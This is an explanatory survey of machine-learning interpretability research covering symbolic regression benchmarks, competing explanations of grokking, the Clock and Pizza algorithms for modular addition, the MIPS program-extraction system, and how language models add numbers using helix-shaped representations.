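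The 2025 edition of SRBench, described in *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025), includes 25 programs, but not AI Feynman. No program did best on every dataset. The datasets include small sets of historical measurements, such as Edwin Hubble's 32 observations of galaxies and the six data points behind Kepler's law relating a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year. ITEA was the only program to recover any of the known physical laws, and it recovered one, Henrietta Leavitt's law for the brightness of pulsating stars. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) similarly reports that most of 12 methods did poorly on 28 datasets from cosmology, Tegmark's old field.

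The Feynman equations remain a standard test for newer programs. *InsightSR* (2026), which uses a language model to guide its search, reports recovering 95% of the 100 equations exactly. But the model almost certainly saw these famous formulas in its training text, so the score may partly reflect memorization. Researchers also still use AI Feynman itself. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) applies it to the Moon's uneven motion. Choosing the coordinates can be most of the discovery, and the paper notes that such programs still depend on experts to do this.

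### What a short formula lets a person check

People can check many properties of a formula without collecting more data. The relativistic momentum formula, for example, has the right units, reduces to mv at low speeds and grows without limit as v approaches c. These properties hold for every allowed value of v, whereas testing a neural network covers only the values tested. Researchers can also build such requirements into the search for formulas. *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* describes programs that reject a candidate formula if they find a counterexample to a required property.

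None of this shows that the formula is true. In the 2025 SRBench results, the formula closest to Kepler's law was

1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78,

where a is the planet's distance from the Sun and both quantities are on a standardized scale. It fits the data almost perfectly and is short enough to read at a glance. But the function tanh never exceeds 1, so the formula never gives a year longer than 2.76 on that scale, however distant the planet. Real planets' years keep getting longer with distance. Anyone who knows the function can see the problem, which is a real advantage over a neural network, but only someone who knows something about planets would realize that it is a problem.

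Udrescu and colleagues warned that people may trust a formula too much when they apply it outside the range of the data, especially if fitting formulas replaces building a theory. They thought the greatest risk was that better methods for finding formulas and programs might bring artificial general intelligence sooner, though they also expected the work to make AI easier to understand.

Formulas have another limit in Tegmark's plan to replace networks with something intelligible. A formula fitted to a network's outputs is known to match the network only on inputs where the two have been compared, so checking the formula does not make the network safe to use. The formula has to replace the network, which is possible only if the task has a short formula. The Feynman test problems were built from short formulas, but no one has found one for recognizing a cat. Michaud and colleagues later reused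 AI Feynman's search on small networks whose tasks call for a program instead of an equation. Liu and others designed Kolmogorov–Arnold networks partly to make formulas easier to extract.

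## Grokking: why a network can generalize long after it has memorized

Researchers can extract a formula or a program from a network only if the network has learned a rule instead of memorizing its training examples. In grokking, a network memorizes its training data and then, after much more training on the same data, suddenly generalizes. Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022). Tegmark's group published two explanations that year, and other researchers have since proposed several more.

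### Filling in arithmetic tables

Power and colleagues trained a network on part of a table, such as a multiplication table, and tested it on the missing entries. Most of the tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, 60 + 50 is 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. Dividing 1 by 2 gives 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which is 1 more than 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

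The network was a small transformer, the type that language models use, with about 400,000 parameters. In the most dramatic run, it trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of generalizing until about step 100,000. It took close to a million steps to do as well on the missing entries as on the training ones.

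When a network overfits by memorizing its training data, engineers do not expect further training to help much, so they often stop when test results stop improving. In this run, they would have stopped long before the network learned to divide.

Grokking also differs from double descent, in which test error rises and then falls again as the network grows or trains for longer. Grokking is the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, which can happen even if test results never get worse in between. The two can occur together, as in the division run, where the test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell.

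Less training data makes the delay longer. For a table of permutations of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the entries in the training set, removing one more percentage point increased the typical wait by 40% to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% makes the wait five to eight times as long. With large training sets, the training and test results improve almost together. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights during training, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes that Power and colleagues tried. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalized within the training time allowed, even with 95% of the entries in the training set.

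### How parallelograms let a network add

Tegmark's group first studied a simpler network, in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022). In this network, each whole number i has an embedding E_i, a list of trainable numbers that represents it. To add i and j, the network adds their embeddings and passes only the result to a decoder, an ordinary network that must output i + j.

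This design makes generalization easy to explain. Suppose the network has learned from its training data that 6 + 8 is 14, but has never seen 5 + 9. If E₅ + E₉ equals E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same input for both pairs and must give 14 for both. The four embeddings are then the corners of a parallelogram. If all the embeddings lie at equal steps along a line, so that E_k = a + kb, any two pairs of numbers with the same sum form such a parallelogram.

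Training can produce the parallelograms. The training set might contain 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, which both equal 14. If the decoder gives different outputs for different inputs, the network can get both right only if E₆ + E₈ = E₅ + E₉. Each pair of training examples with the same total therefore gives an equation for the embeddings.

Consider the numbers 0 to 5, which form 21 different sums if i + j and j + i count as one. Suppose that the training set consists of 0+4, 1+3, 1+5, 2+4, 3+3, 0+2 and 1+1. Their totals give four independent equations:

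- E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁
- E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃
- E₁ + E₅ = E₂ + E₄
- E₂ + E₄ = 2E₃

If 0 sits at position 0 on a line and 1 at position 1, the first equation puts 2 at position 2. The second places 4 one step beyond 3, and combining it with the last equation puts 3 at position 3 and 4 at position 4. The remaining equation then puts 5 at position 5. Seven examples therefore determine the whole layout, except for where the line starts and how long its steps are. (Liu and colleagues count eight examples because their list includes 2 + 4 twice.) The network can answer 2 + 2, which it has never seen, because the embeddings of 2 and 2 have the same sum as those of 1 and 3.

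Without the example 3 + 3, the last equation disappears. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 are still evenly spaced, and so are 3, 4 and 5, but nothing determines the gap between the two groups. The second group could start at position 10, and then the decoder would receive 4 for 2 + 2 and 11 for 1 + 3. Even with the full layout, the decoder needs at least one example of each total, because it can't learn which output to give for 5 without a sum that makes 5.

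### An effective loss

Physicists often replace a complicated system with a simpler one that behaves in a similar way, which they call an effective theory. Liu and colleagues did this by leaving out the decoder and treating the embeddings as particles that attract and repel each other. They assumed that training moves the particles so as to reduce an effective loss,

ℓ = average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² ÷ Σ|E_k|²,

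where the average runs over all pairs of training examples i + j and m + n with the same total. For example, if the numbers are 0, 1 and 2 and the training set includes 0+2 and 1+1, placing them at −1, 1 and 0 gives a loss of 3²/2, or 4.5. Placing them in order at −1, 0 and 1 gives zero. The embeddings cannot reduce the loss by all shrinking to zero, because the sum of their squares stays constant under these equations.

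The theory predicts whether a network will find the line and how long it will take. Any departure from the line is a mixture of patterns, each of which fades at its own rate λ. Two patterns never fade, because shifting or stretching the line does not change the loss. The waiting time is proportional to 1/λ for the slowest of the others. If the training set leaves a gap undetermined, as in the example without 3+3, this rate is zero and the network never finds the line. Extra data usually increases the rate, which explains why larger training sets shorten the wait.

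For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that the chance that the embeddings form a line rises sharply when the training set contains about 40% of the 55 possible sums. Real networks of this design showed a transition at the same point. The predicted waiting times matched experiments only in their general trend, probably because the theory omits the decoder. The definition of a good layout is also too strict for embeddings with many dimensions, since a network can have a line in one dimension and ignore the disorder in the rest.

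### Four phases of learning

In practice, a powerful decoder that learns quickly can memorize the sums of randomly placed embeddings before the embeddings line up. Liu and colleagues trained many networks with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and different amounts of weight decay on the decoder. They sorted the results into four phases, using 90% accuracy within 100,000 steps as the standard for success.

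| Phase | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Succeeds | Succeeds less than 1,000 steps later |
| Grokking | Succeeds | Succeeds, but at least 1,000 steps later |
| Memorization | Succeeds | Fails |
| Confusion | Fails | Fails |

Liu and colleagues plot training outcomes by learning rate and weight decay. A capable decoder that learns quickly falls in the memorization phase. A decoder that learns quickly under strong weight decay is too simple even to fit the training data, and falls in the confusion phase. Grokking lies between comprehension and memorization, so the researchers regard it as a sign of badly chosen training settings.

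Liu and colleagues found similar behavior in a transformer learning addition modulo 53. Its embeddings showed no visible pattern while it was memorizing and formed a circle when it generalized. Randomly switching off a large share of the neurons during training, a technique called dropout, made it generalize in under 1,000 steps and removed the delay. They also produced grokking on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The arrangement of number embeddings cannot explain the delay there, because the network's inputs are images.

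### Omnigrok and the size of the weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) looked for a cause of grokking that would apply to any kind of data. They focused on the weight norm w, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For each value of w, they trained a network, rescaling its weights after every step to keep the norm fixed, and recorded the lowest training loss it could reach and its test loss.

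A network with very small weights cannot fit the data, so its training loss is high. As the weight norm w increases, the training loss falls and then stays close to zero, so its graph is L-shaped. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm w_c, in what the paper calls the Goldilocks zone. When w is larger than w_c, a network can fit the training data perfectly in many ways, most of which do not generalize.

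A network that starts with large weights therefore quickly finds a nearby solution that only memorizes. The training loss is then almost zero, so it no longer pushes the weights in any direction. Weight decay still shrinks them, and if it is the only remaining influence, the norm falls exponentially from its starting value w₀. The time it takes to reach w_c is

t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ,

where γ is the strength of the weight decay. If the weights start at twice the right size, the wait is 0.69 units of time for γ = 1 and 23 units for γ = 0.03. Without weight decay or anything similar, the network never generalizes. Starting at four times the right size instead of twice only doubles the wait.

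To test this, Liu and colleagues had one small network learn to imitate another from 100 examples. When the learner's initial weights were twice their usual size, it failed to generalize without weight decay, generalized late with a weight decay of γ = 0.03, and generalized sooner with γ = 1. When they were half their usual size, it always generalized quickly. In a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the waiting time was inversely proportional to γ over about two orders of magnitude. This rule held over a narrower range on MNIST, where networks with very little weight decay generalized sooner than the rule predicts.

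The theory also predicted that training on little data with large starting weights would produce grokking. On MNIST, Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and scaled up the starting weights. The network soon fitted the training images, but its test accuracy improved much later. They saw a weaker effect when they trained a network to classify 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative. With starting weights six times larger than usual, it fitted the reviews within 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000. A network predicting a property of molecules also showed a late drop in test loss when its starting weights were three times larger than usual. That network had no weight decay, so something else in the training must have had the same effect.

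Arithmetic produces grokking even with the usual starting weights, and *Omnigrok* explains this using the group's earlier work on embeddings. For addition modulo 97, a decoder must handle up to 9,409 cases with random embeddings, but only about 97 with well-ordered ones. Memorizing with random embeddings therefore requires much larger weights than generalizing with well-ordered ones. In the transformer, the weight norm rose as the network memorized, then fell below its starting value as it generalized. On images, a network can do fairly well without improving the representation it is given, so the difference in weight size is much smaller.

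Liu and colleagues then used the theory to remove grokking from the addition task. They initialized the transformer's weights at 0.8 times their usual norm and held the norm constant throughout training. Training and test accuracy rose almost together. This is good evidence that weight size affects the delay, but it does not establish that the weights must shrink in every case of grokking.

### A rule that forms before the test scores improve

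*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines how a trained transformer calculates its answers, which neither of the group's theories does. The transformer was trained on addition modulo 113. It had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle, and to add numbers by adding their angles. It did this at five frequencies, or speeds of going round the circle. For each possible answer c to a + b, it added up five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each frequency w. All five cosines equal 1 when c is the right answer, and partly cancel for the others. The group later found that small networks sometimes use a different method, and named the two algorithms Clock and Pizza.

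Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it at earlier stages of training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did on the training data without them. The network memorized the data in its first 1,400 epochs (full passes through the training data). Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually came to rely on the five frequencies, while its ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The test loss fell suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the remaining memorized answers.

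The sudden jump was therefore the end of a gradual process. That process did not show in the test scores for 8,000 epochs, which is a good reason to study networks from the inside. But researchers must know the finished algorithm to make the two measurements, and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when a new network would generalize. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still calls grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

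### Why weight decay favors the rule

Weight decay would not remove the memorized answers if memorizing took smaller weights than generalizing. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain the outcome by comparing the efficiency of the two solutions. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and a larger lead for the right answer means a lower loss. The more efficient solution produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm.

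A network needs a larger weight norm to memorize more examples, while a general rule needs the same norm however many examples there are. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient for small training sets and the rule for large ones, with a critical size at which they are equally efficient. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on enough data that they used the rule almost exclusively. The weight norm needed to produce a given logit grew with the amount of data in the memorizing networks but not in the others.

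The theory also led them to two previously unreported effects. They took a network that had already generalized and continued training it on a small part of the original data. As they expected, it went back to memorizing, which they call ungrokking. Accuracy dropped sharply below a certain data size, which was the same for every strength of weight decay, as the theory requires. They also looked for networks that would end with a mixture of the two solutions. Among 200 runs with training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly ended this way, and one reached a test accuracy of 83%.

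Ungrokking is hard to explain with parallelograms alone. If the embeddings already lie on a line, the effective loss is zero for any subset of the training data, so removing examples does not move them. Efficiency explains why the network returns to memorizing. Varma and colleagues regard the *Omnigrok* results as consistent with their theory, since large starting weights can slow the development of the general rule. They also say that their explanation is incomplete, because it depends on weight decay and some networks grok without it.

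### Grokking while the weights grow

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) gave examples of such networks in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, which distinguishes lazy from rich training. In lazy training, the weights move so little that each one's effect on the output stays about the same as at the start, so the network behaves like a linear model that combines fixed features. In rich training, the features change to suit the task. On this account, a network groks if it first fits its training data lazily, with unsuitable features, and later learns better ones.

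Their main example is a function of D variables that depends only on the square of one weighted sum of them. A lazy network needs a number of examples proportional to D² to learn it, while a network that learns features needs a number proportional to D. For 100 variables, that is something like 10,000 examples versus 100. When the size of the training set is between these two amounts, a network that starts lazily can fit its training data long before it generalizes. Kumar and colleagues observed this with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and the weight norm increased during training. It also increased in a network that grokked on modular arithmetic.

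They multiplied the network's output by a constant to control the delay without changing the starting weights. A large constant makes training lazier and lengthened the delay, while a small one removed it. The same adjustment made grokking gradually disappear in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Kumar and colleagues conclude that large starting weights cause grokking in *Omnigrok* only indirectly, by making training lazy. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) analyzes both kinds of training mathematically and describes these observations as consistent with its results.

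### When rounding errors stop learning

Experiments had given conflicting results on whether grokking needs weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' network, trained on 30% of the table, never generalized without weight decay or a similar constraint. But Power and colleagues' network grokked division without weight decay when trained on 50% of the table. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues at Imperial College London trace the difference to how computers round numbers.

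Once a network gets every training example right, it can reduce its loss by multiplying all its logits by a constant greater than 1, which doesn't change its answers. With two possible answers, the softmax turns a lead of 2 into a probability of 88%, as it did for the cat image, and a lead of 20 into almost exactly 100%. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorization, training mostly scales up the logits in this way, which delays generalization.

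It can also stop learning altogether. The softmax adds up an exponential for each possible answer, and the usual 32-bit numbers hold only about seven decimal digits. When the right answer's logit is 17 ahead of another, the smaller exponential is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ of the larger one, so it is lost when the two are added. If this happens to all the wrong answers, the computed loss is exactly zero, and the training signal for the right answer vanishes. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In their tests, generalization stopped when the collapse began, which happened earlier with less precise arithmetic and with smaller training sets.

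Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. Networks then grokked on three common tasks without weight decay, including in a setting where networks with the standard softmax had done no better than chance. Their weight norms increased substantially as they grokked. The researchers also wrote a training algorithm that removes the useless part of each step, and networks trained with it generalized quickly, without the long period of memorization. When they represented each number by a random string of 14 binary digits, instead of giving it its own input, training and test accuracy rose together.

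### Which explanations conflict

Several of these accounts explain different aspects of grokking and can all be true of the same network. In the transformer that adds modulo 113, the five frequencies describe the rule it learns, and efficiency explains why weight decay favors that rule over memorized answers. *Omnigrok* estimates how long the change takes. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) claims that earlier work left the length of the delay unexplained, but the formula in *Omnigrok* had already predicted the effect of weight decay on the delay fairly well.

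The main disagreement is over whether the weights must shrink. Kumar and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues both observed grokking while the norm increased, so shrinking weights cannot be necessary in general. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) also argued that the idea of a spherical Goldilocks zone is too strict. These results limit the scope of *Omnigrok* but don't refute its experiments, because shrinking the weights could still be one way to bring about the change. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) similarly concludes that the correlation between norm and grokking is well established but the causal link is unclear.

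The two accounts of grokking without weight decay also cover different cases. The examples that Kumar and colleagues analyzed mathematically use squared error and have no softmax, so softmax collapse cannot cause the delay there. Prieto and colleagues point out that the change from lazy to rich training does not explain why networks with a softmax so often need weight decay to grok. Replacing only the softmax tests the softmax-collapse explanation directly.

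Grokking does not require a change from lazy to rich training either. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it occurs in ridge regression, which fits a linear formula with weight decay. The features are fixed, so the model cannot learn a better representation. It still overfits early, does badly on new data for a long time, and eventually reaches an arbitrarily small error on that data. Xu and colleagues also proved limits on how long the delay lasts, and found that suitable training settings can remove it.

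Features and circuits may still explain grokking in networks that have them, but a theory based on them cannot cover every case if a linear model can show the same delay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) argues that similar learning curves can have different causes, and that the starting weights, the strength of the pattern, weight decay and the amount of data jointly determine whether grokking occurs. In some cases a model has nearly learned the right pattern, but leftover errors from fitting irrelevant details keep its test accuracy low. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that no one has yet proposed a unified explanation. If the causes differ, researchers cannot identify them from test curves alone and will have to test for them by changing the weights, the loss or the data.

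## Finding the algorithm inside a small trained network

A network that has grokked addition gets every answer right, but another network could give the same answers using a different algorithm, much as one person multiplies on paper and another uses logarithms. To show that a network runs a particular algorithm, researchers therefore need evidence from inside it. They have to work out which intermediate results the algorithm would produce and look for them in the activations. They should also find something that a rival algorithm would do differently, and check that damaging the network causes the errors they would expect from the proposed algorithm.

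Networks that learn modular addition usually place the numbers on a circle, but a circle alone does not show that the network uses it to add. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) makes this point about an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and draws their sum. An algorithm for adding a and b has to combine them, so the study looked for terms inside the network that multiply a quantity from a by one from b, and found them.

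### Two ways to add on a clock face

Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. Nanda and colleagues had found that their transformer adds in roughly this way, and *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the method the Clock algorithm.

A network stores the coordinates of a point on the circle, not its angle, so it needs trigonometry to add angles:

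cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Each term multiplies a number from one input by a number from the other. Transformers can do this with attention, which mixes information from different input positions in proportions the network calculates from the input itself. To find out what happens without this ability, Zhong and colleagues trained one ordinary transformer on addition modulo 59 and another with its attention fixed, so that it could only add the two embeddings together. Both learned the task perfectly.

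The second network used a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points. On a clock face, the midpoint between 12 and 1 lies near the rim, in the direction of half past twelve. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the same direction but much closer to the centre, and the midpoint between 6 and 7 lies on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Each of the twelve possible answers has its own line, so the network can get the answer by identifying the line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices, with two opposite slices for each answer.

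This takes absolute values instead of multiplication, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The midpoint has coordinates m cos t and m sin t, where t is half the angle of the answer and m is cos(w(a − b)/2). As |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, subtracting one absolute value from the other gives about |m| cos 2t, and 2t is the angle of the answer. The logit for a possible answer c is then approximately

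|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Clock formula is the same but lacks the first factor, which is the Pizza algorithm's weak point. On a clock face, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is also the centre, so the network cannot distinguish 10 + 4, which gives 2, from 9 + 3, which gives 12. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. The network therefore uses several circles with different spacings, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are not nearly opposite on another.

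### Telling them apart

The extra factor makes it possible to test which algorithm a network uses. The logit of the right answer depends on the distance between a and b in the Pizza algorithm, but not in the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues grouped all pairs by a − b and calculated the ratio of this logit's variation within each group to its overall variation. They call this ratio distance irrelevance. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

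A second test measures how a small change to each embedding affects a logit. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The effects of changing the two embeddings had a similarity of 99% in the first network and 33% in the second.

Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle from the first network. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain distances between a and b. With three circles it reached 91.4%. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the distance, and with three circles it still got every sum right. This is probably their best evidence that the first network uses the Pizza algorithm, because the algorithm predicts which sums the damaged network would get wrong.

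The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the first network's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a formula can fit quite well and describe the wrong algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial logits from each formula and found that the other formula still explained 81% of the variation.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with attention at intermediate strengths. Networks switched quite abruptly from Pizza to Clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Some networks seemed to use both. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others placed the numbers on lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms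 for later work.

### One family or two

These results were evidence against the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar mechanisms. If the hypothesis is false, researchers who work out how one network does a task learn little about how another does it.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two algorithms are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets several small clocks replace one large one. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller clocks, so each neuron instead responds to a group of answers that are close together on its circle. Circles with different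 spacings group the answers differently, and only the right answer fits all the groups. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. The number of different spacings grew only with the logarithm of the modulus.

In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) studied 703 trained networks. For each group of neurons that share a spacing, they plotted the inputs that the neurons receive for every possible sum. The points filled a flat disc, as the Pizza algorithm's midpoints do, in networks with ordinary attention, in networks with fixed attention, and in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

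This weakens the claim that the ordinary transformer multiplies where the other one averages. But the measured differences remain, and the networks still make different mistakes when they lose most of their circles. Whether they run "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare the networks to two programmers' versions of the same search procedure, written with different data structures. The details still matter for predicting which sums a network might get wrong.

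*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that a neuron's random starting weights determine which spacing it ends up with.

### MIPS: from a network to a Python program

Zhong and colleagues had to think of the Pizza algorithm before they could test for it. Michaud and colleagues tried to automate the whole process. Their system, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), starts from examples of a task and produces a Python program. It uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a few numbers, called the hidden state, after each item. Anything such a network retains from earlier items has to be in its hidden state.

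MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task, choosing from about 75 million combinations of sizes and giving some dimensions priority over others when minimizing. It trains five networks at each size, each with different starting weights, and moves to larger sizes until one network gets every test answer right. Then it searches downwards for the smallest size that works. The result is often easy to interpret. For example, a network that has to repeat the item from k steps earlier needs k + 1 numbers in its hidden state, one for each item it must store.

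MIPS next puts the weights into a standard form. It transforms the hidden state so that its numbers interact as little as possible, removes unnecessary constants and rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number. Without this step, the program for adding the last five items in a list had five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and confusing rules for updating them. With it, the five variables held the last five items, and the program added them up.

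MIPS then turns the hidden states into bits or whole numbers. If the states form four clusters, they can represent two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Whole numbers appear as evenly spaced points, some of which may be missing. For example, the gaps between hidden states of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so the states stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 with 0.2 added.

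The network is now equivalent to a table that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the table, using logical formulas for bits. For whole numbers, it tries a linear formula first and then the brute-force search from AI Feynman. Finally, it puts the formulas into a Python loop.

For binary addition, the program is a ripple-carry adder, the ordinary method of working through the digits with a carry bit. At each step, it outputs 1 if an odd number of the three bits (the two digits and the carry) are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about programs, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, not only those in the test set. They had to do this part by hand.

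Researchers extracted simple machines of this kind from recurrent networks in the 1990s, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. MIPS added automatic simplification and a search for readable formulas.

### What the score shows

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, and it solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS did not.

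Michaud and colleagues warn that their benchmark "can never show that MIPS outperforms any large language model", because language models can write much more complicated programs than these tasks need. It can only show whether MIPS solves some problems that a language model misses. The selection of tasks also favoured MIPS, since the team dropped any task that its recurrent networks failed to learn. GPT-4 Turbo guessed the rule from lists of ten items, with three attempts, while the networks trained on thousands of examples. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it doesn't cover later language models.

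MIPS found a program for keeping a running total modulo 3, but not modulo 4 to 8. It could add numbers in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7. Sometimes the hidden states were so noisy that a few entries in the table were wrong, and then no short formula fitted. On other tasks, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network used continuous quantities, so there were no clusters to find. Michaud and colleagues thought both problems could be fixed and many of the failures were near misses.

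### Addition in language models

Large language models can add, though nobody trained them specifically to do it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters each do this. On all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

All three models represent a number as a position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the arrangement a generalized helix. To add 27 and 35, a model could start at 7 on the circle that repeats every 10 and move 5 further to reach 2, the last digit of 62. The circle that repeats every 100 gives the approximate position, and the line can distinguish 62 from 162.

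To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum such as 12 + 35. They replaced its representation of 12 with the one their formula gives for 27, and measured how much the logit for 62, the sum of 27 and 35, rose. On average, the nine-term formula raised the logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for GPT-J's full representation of the right number, 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with nine dimensions, and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on three other tasks, including division by 5, so GPT-J probably represents numbers in other ways too.

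Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J's layers. Attention in layers 9 to 14 mostly copies the helices for the two numbers to the end of the question. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to get 80% of the sums right.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect that this step uses the trigonometric identity for adding angles. The evidence so far does not rule out something closer to the Pizza algorithm, which also ends with the sum on a circle. The dispute over the small networks was about this same step. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock might be only one of several methods that a model uses at once. They also note that Nikankin and colleagues argued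 in 2024 that language models instead do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb in individual neurons.

### If large models are made of separate skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of scaling laws based on separate skills, called quanta. To look for quanta in real language models, the researchers automatically grouped the models' predictions by how each one would change the weights in training. The frequencies of these groups roughly followed the power law that the theory requires, but the researchers call this result tentative.

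*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how error falls as networks grow, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with longer training. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses quanta to explain why a larger model helps less when there is too little training text. Training on the same text again does not teach a model rare skills that the text lacks.

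The power law implies that explaining a large model one skill at a time would take a long time. If the error after the first n skills is proportional to 1/n^α, halving the unexplained part means explaining 2^(1/α) times as many skills. That is twice as many if α is 1, and 1,024 times as many if α is 0.1.

### Proofs about a network

A good explanation of a network should also make the network's properties easier to prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks are right 99.92% of the time. Running a network on all 16,777,216 possible inputs proves its accuracy, but this is impractical for networks with longer inputs.

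Gross and colleagues found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and then copy whatever they attend to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The researchers used these facts to write shorter proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
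| Treat the network's parts separately and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights that look like noise. A proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. In practice they hardly affect the answers, but the worst-case error grows quickly as one part of the network feeds into another. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to such proofs for larger networks. The Dafny proof for binary addition avoided the problem because it concerned the extracted program, which has no noise. Tegmark's safety proposal relies on extraction for the same reason.

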